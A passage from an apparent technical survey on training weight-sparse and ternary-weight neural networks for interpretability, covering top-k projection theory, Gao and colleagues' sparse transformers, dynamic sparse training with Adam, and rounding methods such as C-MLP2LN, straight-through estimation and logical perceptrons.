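In the two-weight example M is 1, so steps between 0.83 and 1 satisfy the convergence proof and also escape the worse solution. Beck and Eldar give a case in which no permitted step escapes the worse solution. Both targets are 1, but an error in w₂ raises the loss more than the same error in w₁. From (1, 0), any step below the limit leaves w₂ smaller than 1, so the projection always deletes it. In another of their two-variable examples, steps between about 0.005 and 0.02 always lead to the best solution, while smaller steps can lead to a much worse solution, depending on where training starts.

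They also ran a small regression problem in which the solution could use two of five variables. From 1,000 random starting points, step-then-project found the best pair 329 times with one step size and 340 times with another. A slower method, which tests every swap of a used variable for an unused one, found it 813 times. Testing every swap would be impractical after each update of a network with millions of weights, but the comparison shows how often top-k zeroing can settle on the wrong weights even in a tiny problem.

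### Stronger guarantees need assumptions that networks break

Researchers in signal processing call this method iterative hard thresholding. In *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing* (2008), Blumensath and Davies used it to recover a sparse list of numbers from a limited set of measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. They proved that the bound on the error halves at each iteration, down to a level set by the noise and by how far the true list is from being sparse. The proof requires measurements that nearly preserve the Euclidean length of every list with at most 3k nonzero entries. Roughly, this means that the entries in any small group must affect the measurements in largely different ways.

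Jain, Tewari and Kar (2014), in *On Iterative Hard Thresholding Methods for High-dimensional M-Estimation*, objected that real data often violate this requirement. If two variables have a correlation above 5/6, they noted, none of the earlier results offered any guarantee, no matter how much data one collected. Their own theorem allows strong correlations but asks for more nonzero weights. Let M and m be the greatest and least curvature of the loss when only a limited number of weights change, and suppose m is above zero. Take the best solution with k* nonzero weights as a benchmark. If training keeps

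k ≥ 32(M/m)² k*

weights and uses a step of 2/(3M), its loss comes as close as one likes to the benchmark's loss or falls below it. With M/m = 10, training has to keep 3,200 weights for every one that the benchmark uses.

The extra weights help because a looser projection changes the weights less. Suppose the projection keeps 50 of 100 weights. The squared distance it moves them is at most 50/95 of their squared distance to any list with five nonzero entries. *Between hard and soft thresholding* (2018) calls this type of result "restricted optimality" because it compares the outcome with the best sparser solution, not the best equally sparse one. The paper explains that guaranteeing the best equally sparse solution requires strong assumptions.

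Networks learn from random batches of data, so their gradients are noisy. Peste, Iofinova and colleagues (2021) extended the theory to this case in *AC/DC*. They assume that some sparse list of weights reaches the lowest possible loss, that the curvature is bounded along sparse directions, and that the gradient's largest entries are sizeable whenever the loss is well above its minimum. Under these conditions, top-k zeroing gets close to the minimum, and the remaining gap depends on the gradient noise. Without the last assumption, they prove only that a version of the method finds sparse points where the gradient is nearly zero.

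Real networks break most of these assumptions:

- The least curvature is not above zero, because the loss is flat along any path that only rescales a ReLU neuron.
- The greatest curvature has no fixed bound. Even with one weight v after another weight w, the squared error ½(vwx − y)² contains a fourth power of the weights, and its curvature grows with them. Beck and Eldar exclude losses of this type from their convergence proof for top-k zeroing.
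- A small gradient does not imply a good network. If every weight in a network with a hidden layer is zero, every weight's slope is also zero, although the loss may be high.
- At extreme sparsity, there may be no sparse list of weights that matches the best dense network.

The theorems also assume plain gradient steps, whereas most language models are trained with Adam or a variant. They therefore can't guarantee that a training run will converge, but they do show two things to watch: how large the updates are compared with the smallest surviving weight, and how much freedom training has before the limit becomes strict.

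### The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues presented their work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Their models follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most have eight layers, 2,048 residual channels and a context of 256 tokens. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The limit on nonzero weights covers the attention and MLP weights, the biases, and the tables that convert tokens to residual channels and back. Because the limit fixes the number of nonzero weights, Gao and colleagues can widen a model without giving it more connections.

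Two of OpenAI's models wrote the Python code used for training. About 10 billion tokens are especially simple and repetitive code, and another 25 billion are closer to the full variety of Python. Some of the smaller experiments used only the simple part. The vocabulary has only 2,048 tokens. Gao and colleagues hoped that simple data would make circuits visible in smaller models, but they did not test this by training on ordinary code.

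Several features of the design are there to make zeros meaningful or to keep the few available weights free for interesting work.

| Design choice | Purpose | What Gao and colleagues report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the largest quarter of the activations stay nonzero at most points | Makes each neuron active less often | Helps up to a point, then worsens the balance between loss and circuit size |
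| RMSNorm, which rescales the residual channels without subtracting their average | Keeps a zero at zero | No separate test |
| A dense table of which token tends to follow which | Spares the sparse weights from memorizing common pairs | Lowers the loss |
| Small attention heads with 16 channels | Gives each head fewer jobs | Seems to make heads easier to interpret, but runs less efficiently |
| Attention sinks, which let a head attend to almost nothing | Gives heads a way to stay inactive | Cleaner attention circuits, with little effect on loss; used in some models only |
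| No information about token position | Simplifies the model | Roughly neutral for loss; an earlier version with separate position channels was easier to interpret |

The table of token pairs has about 4.2 million entries, all exempt from the sparsity limit. A reader can still understand it easily, because each entry only makes one token more or less likely to follow another.

### One update, step by step

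Each training update has four parts:

1. Compute the slope of the loss for every weight, including those at zero. If the root mean square of the slopes exceeds 1, scale them all down until it equals 1.
2. Update every weight with AdamW, a common version of Adam.
3. In each matrix, keep the weights of largest magnitude and set the rest to zero, but leave every neuron and attention channel with at least four nonzero weights.
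4. During the first half of training, lower the number of weights that the next projection will keep, and adjust the learning rate to match.

AdamW stores two running averages for each weight, called moments. One tracks the slope and the other tracks the squared slope. Apart from weight decay, the weight moves by

η · (average slope) / (√(average squared slope) + ε)

With the usual tiny ε, a weight whose slope stays the same moves by about η per update, whether the slope is large or small. A zeroed weight can then return only if the smallest surviving weight in its matrix is smaller than roughly η. Gao and colleagues use an unusually large ε of 0.1, so for slopes far below 0.1 the update is about 10η times the slope, much as in plain gradient descent. This may help the projection choose among zeroed weights by how much each would reduce the loss, though this is an inference from the formula,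 not a reason they give.

Both the gradients and the optimizer's moments stay dense. The projection ranks the weights after the update, so all the gradients must be computed before it is clear which ones matter. Storing fewer moments is possible, but it hurt training in early experiments. Gao and colleagues tried storing them only for the most important weights, using several measures of importance and various multiples of the number of nonzero weights. Training always suffered noticeably unless they kept impractically many.

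An approximate top-k seemed to work during training as long as the last few steps were exact. One approximate method did hurt the model, because it divided each matrix into groups that happened to line up with its rows and so unintentionally limited the weights row by row.

Gao and colleagues also tried replacing top-k zeroing with a penalty on a smooth estimate of the number of nonzero weights, following a 2018 method by Louizos and colleagues. On a toy language task, the penalty gave a slightly higher loss than top-k zeroing at every level of sparsity. A strong penalty often drove all the weights to zero, and the model stopped learning. They had to turn off the penalty below a minimum number of nonzero weights, which in effect partly restored a hard constraint.

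### Annealing from dense to sparse

Training begins with all weights allowed to be nonzero, and the limit on nonzero weights then falls linearly until it reaches its target halfway through training. For the largest and sparsest models, Gao and colleagues found it better to spread this decrease over 80% of training.

The two-weight example suggests why a dense start helps. Without a constraint, training reaches (1, 1.2). Keeping only the larger weight then gives (0, 1.2), the best sparse solution, whatever the step size. This example is unusually easy because neither weight affects the ideal value of the other. In a network, deleting one connection changes the ideal values of the remaining weights, so they need time to adjust between deletions.

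A linear schedule also removes a growing share of the remaining weights as annealing proceeds. If the target is to keep one weight in a thousand, half of the weights remain halfway through the annealing, and about a tenth remain when it is 90% complete. The last tenth of the annealing then removes 99% of those. This could explain why the sparsest models benefit from a longer schedule, although Gao and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

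The evidence on annealing is mixed. Spreading it over much of training reportedly helps substantially, but some schedules that dropped to the target within the first few steps reached a similar final loss. If fast schedules work that well, long annealing may matter less than the main recipe implies, or only in combination with other settings.

A programming error adds to the doubt. The weights in the attention and MLP layers followed the intended schedule, but the biases and the token tables went from dense to sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training. When Gao and colleagues corrected this, the loss and the circuits became very slightly worse, so they kept the error. Sudden tightening is evidently not always harmful, at least in those parts of the model, but this doesn't show that it would work for the whole network.

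### Keeping the run stable

Gao and colleagues raise the learning rate at the start of training and lower it toward the end, as is common, but they also multiply it by 1/√L0, where L0 is the current number of nonzero weights. This factor grows about 32-fold by the time annealing has lowered the limit to one nonzero weight in a thousand. When annealing is 90% complete, the factor is only about three times its starting value. Without this adjustment, annealing brought no benefit.

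Such large learning rates can make a run diverge. Gao and colleagues describe limiting the size of the gradient as essential for stability. Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 1% of training, was critical at high learning rates and allowed a substantially lower loss. A longer warmup was slightly better. They searched for the best learning rate in every experiment, so anyone who copies the recipe with a fixed learning rate may get worse results.

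Training on more tokens lowered the loss but unexpectedly tended to make the circuits larger. A falling loss is therefore not evidence that the network is becoming easier to interpret.

Gao and colleagues ran their experiments at different times with slightly different settings, and they warn that numbers from different comparisons are hard to relate to each other. Their tests show which changes helped in their setup, but not how much each would help elsewhere.

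The training method also works outside the original code and data. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori copied it almost exactly, applied it to short English stories and obtained sparse models with circuits that looked interpretable. Drori's code also ran about three times as fast in tests. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe a variation by Drori that joins a sparse core to a dense output layer, which recovers more of the capability lost under full sparsity. Like the dense table of token pairs, this output layer is exempt from the constraint.

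### Dead neurons

A neuron is dead when it no longer affects the output and training can't revive it. Suppose a neuron computes h = ReLU(w · x) and passes v · h to the next layer, and let δ be the slope of the loss with respect to what that layer receives. The slopes for the neuron's weights are

- for the outgoing weight v: δ · h
- for each incoming weight: δ · v · (its input), or zero if the neuron is inactive

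If the projection removes only the incoming weights, h becomes zero and so does the gradient for v. But v is still nonzero, so the incoming weights can receive a gradient through it. For a ReLU, this depends on the derivative the program uses at exactly zero, while the smoother function in Gao and colleagues' models avoids the problem. If the projection removes only v, the neuron still produces an output, so v can grow back. When both sides are zero, all the gradients are zero too, so neither computing dense gradients nor using a large learning rate can help.

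Top-k zeroing makes it likely that some neurons will lose all their weights at once, because it ranks weights across a whole matrix and a neuron's weights can be uniformly small. Peste and colleagues saw a related effect in image classifiers. Even when they lifted the constraint for a while, a small share of weights stayed at zero because the projection had removed their entire filter (a group of weights that detects one visual pattern).

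The minimum of four nonzero weights per neuron is meant to keep neurons from dying, but Gao and colleagues are not sure they would use it again, because it raises the loss and its effect on readability is unclear. It may also keep irrelevant neurons alive. A random sample of neurons would then include some that do little, which could make the model look less interpretable than its working parts are. Even with the rule, many neurons died. Gao and colleagues hope that better ways of restarting dead neurons will make training more efficient, and they think their method explores too few combinations of connections.

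### Why sparser networks may need larger learning rates

The two-weight example suggests one possible reason for the 1/√L0 factor. As the limit tightens, only the largest weights survive, so the smallest surviving weight is likely to be larger, and a zeroed weight needs a bigger update to replace it. Raising the learning rate would still allow such replacements, whereas a constant rate would fix the choice of connections early. This is an inference that Gao and colleagues did not test.

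The best learning rate can rise with sparsity for reasons other than connections being replaced. In *Sparse maximal update parameterization*, Dey, Bergsma and Hestness (2024) trained GPT-like models in which a random set of weights stayed at zero throughout, so no connection could replace another. The best learning rate still rose with sparsity.

Dey and colleagues explain that a neuron with fewer nonzero weights adds up fewer terms, so its output shrinks, as do the gradients that flow back through it and the effect of each update. If a neuron has N possible inputs and a share d of its weights is nonzero, moving each nonzero weight by about η in a helpful direction changes the neuron's output in proportion to η · d · N. To keep that change constant as d falls, η has to grow in proportion to 1/d. They also increase the variance of the starting weights by the same factor. With both corrections,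 one learning rate worked for every level of sparsity they tried. When 99.2% of the affected weights were zero, the loss was 11.9% lower than with standard settings.

When one weight in a thousand is nonzero, their rule would raise the learning rate 1,000-fold, while Gao and colleagues' recipe raises it 32-fold. The setups differ, however. Gao and colleagues start with a dense network, so they have no sparse starting weights to rescale, and their projection keeps the largest weights instead of a random set, which should shrink the signals less. Experiments directly support the signal-size explanation, and the two-weight mechanism may also contribute when connections can change. Comparing the best learning rates for fixed and changing connections, with everything else equal, would help separate the two effects.

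### Earlier methods that drop and regrow connections

Gao and colleagues' annealing is similar to Zhu and Gupta's gradual pruning. Many later methods aimed instead to save computation during training, so they could not start with a dense network or compute every gradient at every step.

The usual solution was to keep the number of connections fixed and periodically replace some of them. For example, a program might delete the weakest tenth of the connections every hundred updates and activate the same number of new ones. Sparse Evolutionary Training (2018) picks the new connections at random. RigL (2020) picks those with large gradients, which requires the full gradient only when connections are replaced. Top-KAST (2021) uses a small set of weights to compute the output but updates a larger set, so weights outside the small set can enter it.

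Top-KAST also differs from Gao and colleagues' method by keeping the values of excluded weights instead of setting them to zero, so their updates can accumulate. In the two-weight example with a step of 0.1, an excluded w₂ that kept its value would pass 1 on the ninth update and become active. But w₁ would then start to grow in the same way, and without some further restraint the two weights could keep alternating between active and excluded.

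AC/DC, a method from Peste and colleagues, alternates between phases in which all weights can change and phases in which only the top k can. In the two-weight example, a dense phase of 18 updates with a step of 0.1 would lift w₂ above 1, and the next projection would keep it. Peste and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 for the same number of passes through the data with each method. With 95% of the weights at zero, AC/DC reached 73.1% accuracy, against 72.0% for Top-KAST and at most 69.7% for RigL. The dense network reached 76.8%. AC/DC used more computation than the other two sparse methods, so the comparison does not show that it is better for the same amount of computation.

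Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues had already given a reason to expect this in *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*. They searched for a path from a poor sparse solution to a good one along which the loss never rises, and found such paths only when the network didn't have to stay sparse along the way.

Exchanging connections can also disturb training. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, trained language models of up to a billion parameters and saw the loss jump after each exchange. Deleting connections without adding new ones caused no jumps, so the new connections were the cause. Keeping the Adam moments of the regrown weights largely removed the jumps, so the problem was mainly that these weights had been restarting without their moments.

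The formula for Adam shows why. Late in training, a regrown weight starts with both running averages at zero. Adam's usual settings put 10% of the newest slope into the first average and 0.1% of its square into the second, so the first update is

0.1 / √0.001 ≈ 3.2 times the learning rate

regardless of how steep the slope is. If the slope stays the same, the updates continue to grow and peak at about 6.6 times the learning rate after a dozen steps. Established weights usually move by less than the learning rate. Gao and colleagues avoid this by storing moments for zeroed weights too. Their settings would limit the damage in any case, because they put 5% of each squared slope into the second average. The first update of a weight without history would then be about 0.45 times the learning rate, and later ones would peak at about 1.1 times.

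Peste and colleagues do the opposite in their image classifiers and clear the optimizer's memory at the start of every dense phase, because the stored values for deleted weights are out of date. The two findings are compatible because the optimizer they use for these networks keeps only an average of past gradients and does not divide by a second average, so a weight without history takes a small first step instead of a large one.

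To fix this, Xiao and colleagues correct the averages for each regrown weight's age and raise its learning rate gradually over ten updates. They also multiply the learning rate by 1/√d, where d is the share of nonzero weights, as Gao and colleagues do. Xiao and colleagues tested the parts separately on a model with 350 million parameters, a tenth of which were nonzero. The scores are perplexities, which measure how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.

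| Training method | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| Random exchange of connections, ordinary Adam | 29.0 |
| With the larger learning rate only | 28.2 |
| With gradual warmup of new connections only | 27.7 |
| With both | 25.9 |
| Same connections throughout | 27.4 |

With ordinary Adam, exchanging connections worked worse than keeping them fixed. It helped only once the new connections stopped disrupting the old ones. The larger learning rate also helped far more with the warmup than alone, which matches Gao and colleagues' experience that their settings depend on one another.

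### Recognizing and correcting failures

A rising or stagnant loss can have several causes, and the wrong remedy may make things worse. For example, raising the learning rate can free frozen connections, but it can also make an unstable run diverge. Recording how many neurons have no nonzero weights and how many connections change between updates helps identify the cause. The remedies below come from the experiments above, while some of the signs are inferences from how each failure works.

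| Failure | Signs | Remedies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divergence | Loss climbs or swings widely, especially at high learning rates | Limit the size of the gradient; raise the learning rate gradually at the start; search for a lower rate |
| Dead neurons | All of a neuron's weights, incoming and outgoing, stay at zero and so do their slopes | Guarantee each neuron a few nonzero weights, at some cost in loss; restart dead neurons |
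| Frozen connections | The same weights survive every projection although some zeroed weights have steep slopes | Start dense; raise the learning rate as the limit tightens; allow dense phases |
| Jump in loss when the constraint tightens | Loss rises just after the limit falls, then recovers slowly | Remove fewer weights at a time; extend the annealing |
| Jump in loss after connections regrow | Loss rises at regular intervals in a sawtooth pattern | Keep the optimizer's moments for zeroed weights; start new connections with small updates |

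## Training a network whose weights become -1, 0 or 1

Top-k zeroing determines which weights become zero but lets the remaining weights take any value, so a reader still has to do arithmetic to find out when a neuron fires. If every remaining weight is 1 or −1, the reader only has to count. Rounding the weights themselves after every update would stall training, so researchers round them gradually, round a copy of them each time the network computes an output, or round them once at the end.

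### Why these values suit logic

Suppose each input is a statement that is either true (1) or false (0). Each nonzero weight then sets one condition: an input with a weight of 1 (evidence for) must be true, and an input with a weight of −1 (evidence against) must be false. Inputs with a weight of 0 are irrelevant. With p positive and n negative weights, the weighted sum always equals the number of conditions met minus n. The threshold that the sum has to reach therefore determines the logic:

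- With a threshold of p, every condition must hold, so the neuron is an AND.
- With a threshold of 1 − n, one condition is enough, so the neuron is an OR.
- Thresholds in between mean "at least so many of these conditions".

Unequal weights make this structure hard to see. For example, a neuron with weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 and a threshold of 1 computes "A and (B or C)", but a reader has to add up the combinations of weights to find this out.

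The correspondence also extends to statements that are partly true. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses a logic in which truth runs from 0 to 1:

- NOT x = 1 − x
- x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x OR y = min(1, x + y)

Joining two half-true statements with AND gives a truth value of 0. A neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and bias, then limits the sum to between 0 and 1, can compute AND and OR exactly if its weights are 1 and −1. The bias must be 1 − p for AND and n for OR, where p is the number of weights equal to 1 and n is the number equal to −1. Neurons with other biases need an extra step before a person can write them as formulas.

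### Rounding gradually: C-MLP2LN

The method that Duch and colleagues introduced in 1997 became known as C-MLP2LN, for "constructive multilayer perceptron converted to a logical network". It raises the pressure on the weights in stages. The loss is

prediction error + λ₁ · ΣW² + λ₂ · ΣW²(W − 1)²(W + 1)²

where the sums run over all the weights. The λ₁ term is ordinary weight decay, so weights that do little to reduce the error end up near zero. The λ₂ term is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and positive everywhere else. Between 0 and 1 it peaks at about 0.58, so by itself it pushes smaller weights toward 0 and larger ones toward 1. Above 1 it rises steeply, which pulls oversized weights back.

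The neurons use a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1, and training makes this step steeper over time. Duch, in *C-MLP2LN, Constructive MLP converted to Logical Network*, gives the procedure:

1. Create one hidden neuron for the first class, with λ₁ = 0.00001, λ₂ = 0 and a sigmoid slope of 1. If progress is slow, train two or more neurons together.
2. Train for as long as the error falls. Then multiply λ₁ by 10, add 1 to the slope and continue. Repeat until a rise in λ₁ makes the error jump, typically more than fivefold.
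3. Go back to the previous λ₁, train until the error settles, and remove every weight below 0.1 in magnitude.
4. Give λ₂ the value of λ₁ and set λ₁ to zero. Slowly raise λ₂ and the slope until every weight lies within 0.05 of −1, 0 or 1.
5. Round the weights and set the slope to 1,000, which makes the neuron practically on or off.
6. Read the neuron's rule, freeze its weights, and add another neuron to handle the remaining examples. Stop when the network classifies everything correctly or has too many rules, then start on the next class.

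For measurements such as petal length, the network needs additional pairs of neurons with adjustable biases. Each pair turns one measurement into a statement about an interval, for example that the petal is between 3 and 5 centimeters long. Without these pairs, the boundary between classes could run at any angle through the space of measurements, and no simple rule would describe it.

The tolerance of 0.05 makes the final rounding fairly safe. Rounding changes the contribution of each true input by at most 0.05, so with nine true inputs it changes the sum by at most 0.45. If the threshold lies halfway between two whole numbers, a change that small cannot affect whether the neuron fires.

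Freezing prevents later neurons from altering a rule that someone has already read. It also makes the method greedy, because training cannot revise an early rule that fits badly with later ones. Duch notes that many equivalent sets of rules may exist, so the set that training finds may not be the only explanation of the data.

On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, Duch and colleagues obtained two rules, with three conditions in total, that were 98.7% accurate. They stopped adding rules when a new one no longer increased the number of correct answers on the test data. Since the test data influenced the choice of rules, the rules could be somewhat less accurate on unseen flowers.

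### Rounding at every forward pass: the straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator, which Leandro credits to Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), keeps a rounded and an unrounded version of each weight. The forward pass, which computes the network's output from its inputs, uses the rounded version. The program then computes the slope of the loss for the rounded weight and applies the update to the unrounded one. Small updates can therefore add up until the unrounded weight crosses a threshold and the rounded weight changes.

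The straight-through slope estimates how the loss would change if the rounded weight could move slightly, although that weight can only jump by a whole unit. This differs from the true gradient of the loss with respect to the stored weight, which is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at a threshold, where the loss jumps. For example, if a stored weight moves from 0.10 to 0.11, the rounded weight stays at 0 and the loss does not change. Training with the true gradient would therefore never change the weights.

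The difference can keep training from settling on the best rounded weight. Suppose a neuron's output equals its one weight, the right answer is 0.4, and the loss is half the squared error. A rounded weight of 0 gives a loss of 0.08, and a rounded weight of 1 gives 0.18, so 0 is better. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a rounding threshold of 1/3, training goes like this:

| Update | Stored weight | Rounded weight | Slope used |
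| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.30 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.4 |

The fifth update returns the stored weight to its starting value, and the cycle repeats. The rounded weight is 1 in two of every five updates, so it averages 0.4, the best value for an unrounded weight. If training stops after the first or fourth update, the network ends up with the worse weight. Lowering the learning rate makes the stored weight swing less, but it still crosses the threshold.

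### Leandro's comparison of three methods

In September 2026 Leandro compared three ways to crystallize a network, which means driving its weights to whole numbers. A network counted as crystallized if the squared distances from its weights to the nearest whole numbers added up to less than 0.001. Leandro tested the methods on six classification datasets from the public UCI repository: Mushroom, Heart Disease, Breast Cancer and three artificial problems with known rules (MONK-1, MONK-2 and MONK-3). Each method ran ten times on each dataset from different random starting points, and Leandro chose its settings using separate validation data.

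The Levenberg-Marquardt method uses the effect of each weight on each training error to choose both the direction and the size of an update. Leandro's 2009 version contained a mistake that made some updates enormous. For a single weight, let j be its effect on an error e, and let μ be a setting that damps the update. The sizes of the old and corrected updates are

- old: e / ((1 + μ) · j)
- corrected: e · j / (j² + μ)

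With e = 1, j = 0.01 and μ = 0.01, the old update is 99 and the corrected one is 0.99. The original program produced updates of length 47 when the weights had a length of about 0.1.

Leandro also added residual connections, which combine a layer's input with its output. The neuron that combines them has two fixed weights of 1, so only its bias can vary. A bias of −1 makes it an AND and a bias of 0 makes it an OR. This neuron is therefore always readable, but the layer feeding into it may not be. On the Heart Disease dataset, the method crystallized in nine of ten runs with residual connections and in none without them.

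The second method was straight-through training with a threshold of 1/3. The third, which Leandro calls proximal, adds two penalties to the loss:

λₛ · Σ abs(w) + λₐ · Σ w²(1 − w²)

Both penalties are off for the first 65% of training, then increase gradually, and near the end Leandro multiplies them by ten. The second term resembles the one in C-MLP2LN but lacks its outer square. The C-MLP2LN term has a minimum at a weight of 1, whereas Leandro's term, as printed, passes through zero there and keeps falling, to −2.8 at a weight of 1.5. It therefore pushes a weight that reaches 1 further out, and only the other parts of the loss and the final rounding hold that weight back.

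All three methods pass the weights through a smooth rounding function during the last 15% of training. For a weight w between 0 and 1, the function is sinⁿ(πw/2), with n rising from 2 to 16. As n grows, the result approaches 0 for any w below 1, although Leandro describes it as approaching ordinary rounding. With n = 16, a weight of 0.9 becomes 0.82. Even with n = 2, the function conflicts with the straight-through threshold. A stored weight of 0.4 counts as 1 in the forward pass, but two applications of the function reduce it to 0.27, which counts as 0. The last phase of training may therefore delete connections that the network had been using.

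The table gives mean accuracy in percent and how often the Levenberg-Marquardt method crystallized. The other two methods crystallized in all 60 of their runs, but this is weak evidence of their quality because both end by rounding every weight. The second column shows the score from always guessing the more common class.

| Dataset | Always guessing the common class | Levenberg-Marquardt with residual connections | Crystallized runs | Straight-through | Proximal penalty |
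| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 66.0 | 66.8 | 6 of 10 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Heart Disease | 60.0 | 57.0 | 9 of 10 | 60.7 | 60.0 |
| MONK-1 | 50.0 | 56.5 | 7 of 10 | 60.0 | 55.8 |
| MONK-2 | 67.1 | 63.1 | 7 of 10 | 70.4 | 67.1 |
| MONK-3 | 52.8 | 71.4 | 10 of 10 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| Breast Cancer | 63.2 | 63.2 (unrounded) | 0 of 10 | 57.2 | 63.2 |

Leandro's list of majority-class shares can't serve as this baseline because it gives 32.4% for MONK-2 and 30.8% for Breast Cancer, and the larger of two classes must make up at least half the examples. The rates above, except the one for MONK-1, come from the proximal runs. On the other five datasets, all ten of those runs collapsed to a network that gives every example the same answer, so its accuracy equals the share of the class it predicts. On MONK-3 the network always predicted the less common class and scored 47.2%, so the majority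 rate is 52.8%.

The results are weak against this baseline. The Levenberg-Marquardt and straight-through methods both average 63.0% over the six datasets, compared with about 60% for always guessing the common class. Leandro nevertheless describes straight-through training as having the best aggregate accuracy. The largest gain over the baseline is 18.6 points, from the Levenberg-Marquardt method on MONK-3. One run there reached 97.2%, but the standard deviation between runs was 21 points. On Mushroom, all three methods stayed within a point of the baseline, while a single rule from Duch and colleagues had classified 98.5% of mushrooms correctly in 1997. The two studies may have used different versions of the data, since Leandro lists 12,374 examples and other studies list 8,124.

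Leandro attributes the collapse to the penalty on magnitudes, which removes useful weights before the second penalty can hold them at 1 or −1. The formula supports this, because both penalties push any weight below about 0.71 toward zero. C-MLP2LN also pushes small weights toward zero, but it checks the error at each stage and steps back when the error jumps. Leandro's schedule raises the penalties on a fixed timetable, which may be why it continues past the point where the network stops working. Searching over many penalty strengths did not prevent the collapse. One proximal run on Heart Disease is an unexplained exception. Leandro reports 85% accuracy for it, so it cannot be one of the ten runs that all scored 60%.

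### Weights that keep a logical meaning throughout training

Another approach is to build the neurons as logical operations from the start and to restrict the weights to a range in which every value has a meaning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Transparent Classification with Multilayer Logical Perceptrons and Random Binarization*, trained such a network, the Multilayer Logical Perceptron. Layers of AND neurons alternate with layers of OR neurons, and each weight between 0 and 1 says how much an input takes part. For inputs x and weights w,

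- AND = the product of all the terms 1 − w(1 − x)
- OR = 1 − the product of all the terms 1 − wx

An input with a weight of 0 contributes a factor of 1, so it has no effect on the product, while an input with a weight of 1 has its full effect. After every update, the program clips the weights to the range from 0 to 1, following the same step-then-project pattern. Wang and colleagues preferred clipping to passing the weights through a sigmoid, because a sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1 and its slope approaches zero near both.

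Rounding every weight above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0 turns the trained network into a Concept Rule Set, a hierarchy of AND and OR rules. Rounding only at the end of training can completely change what the network computes. Suppose an AND neuron has ten false inputs, each with a weight of 0.4. Its output is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. Rounding sets all ten weights to 0, so the inputs no longer have any effect and the output becomes 1.

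To prevent this, Wang and colleagues introduced random binarization. At the start of each pass through the data, the program picks a random subset of the weights, rounds them and holds them fixed while it trains the others. It then restores their old values and picks a new subset. This trains the remaining weights to work alongside rounded ones. The results below are averages over 12 datasets. F1 is a score out of 100 that balances false alarms against missed cases, here averaged over the classes.

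| Model | Average F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Logical perceptron, unrounded | 84.4 |
| The same network, rounded at the end | 47.3 |
| Concept Rule Set trained with random binarization | 87.0 |
| C4.5, a standard decision tree | 84.5 |
| Random forest of 100 trees | 86.8 |

Bergamin, Confalonieri and Aiolli (2025), in *(Sometimes) Less is More*, repeated the training on seven of these datasets and got lower scores than the original results on six. On the board game Connect-4, for example, F1 was 58.6 instead of 65.9. They also added a penalty on the number of active inputs, which shortened the rules on six datasets. On Connect-4, it cut their total length from about 7,700 conditions to 2,300, while F1 fell only from 58.6 to 58.0. On a letter-recognition task, it shortened the rules by three quarters, but F1 fell from 81.0 to 65.5.

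#### The Rule-based Representation Learner

The group behind Concept Rule Sets also developed the Rule-based Representation Learner. Its logical weights again lie between 0 and 1, but the network replaces random binarization with rounding at 0.5 in every forward pass. A final layer with ordinary real-valued weights then adds up the evidence from the rules. *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (2021) presented a first version, and *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account.

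Straight-through training does not work well here, because rounded logical neurons often have no useful slopes. In the AND formula above, if two inputs with a weight of 1 are false, two factors in the product are zero. Changing any single weight leaves at least one zero in place, so every slope is zero and the neuron learns nothing from that example.

Wang and colleagues solve this with gradient grafting, which runs the rounded and unrounded networks side by side. The slope for each weight is the product of

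- how fast the loss would change with the rounded network's output, and
- how fast the unrounded network's output changes with that weight.

For example, an AND neuron might have two false inputs and stored weights of 0.6 and 0.7 when the right answer is 1. The rounded neuron outputs 0, so if the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to the output is −1. The unrounded neuron outputs 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.12, and the slopes of that output with respect to the two weights are −0.3 and −0.4. Multiplying each by −1 gives 0.3 and 0.4, so the update lowers both weights. If both eventually fall below 0.5, they round to 0, and the neuron ignores both inputs and outputs 1.

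In deeper networks, the outputs of the rounded and unrounded versions differ more with each layer, and the gradients taken from the unrounded version become misleading. Wang and colleagues therefore also developed a version that gives each unrounded layer the rounded output of the previous layer. With this change, networks with three logical layers learned better than those with one or two.

In their results, the average F1 score over 14 datasets is 87.4 for the Rule-based Representation Learner, 87.0 for XGBoost (a strong method that combines hundreds of trees), 81.0 for C4.5 and 70.1 for the older Concept Rule Sets. Concept Rule Sets did especially badly on large datasets. In recognizing physical activities, they scored 5.1, while the Rule-based Representation Learner scored 99.0. Some of the gain may come from the final layer, whose weights are not rounded. Bergamin and colleagues argue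 that this layer makes the model harder to interpret, since a reader has to weigh many rules against one another.

#### DR-Net: only the signs matter

Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, avoid rounding most of the weights by making their size irrelevant. Each neuron in the first layer of their network, DR-Net, computes

y = Σwx − (sum of the positive weights) + 1

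and fires only if y is exactly 1. With weights of 2.3 and −0.7, this happens when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Weights of 1 and −1 would give the same result. A positive weight therefore means "this must be true", a negative one "this must be false", and a zero "irrelevant", whatever the magnitudes.

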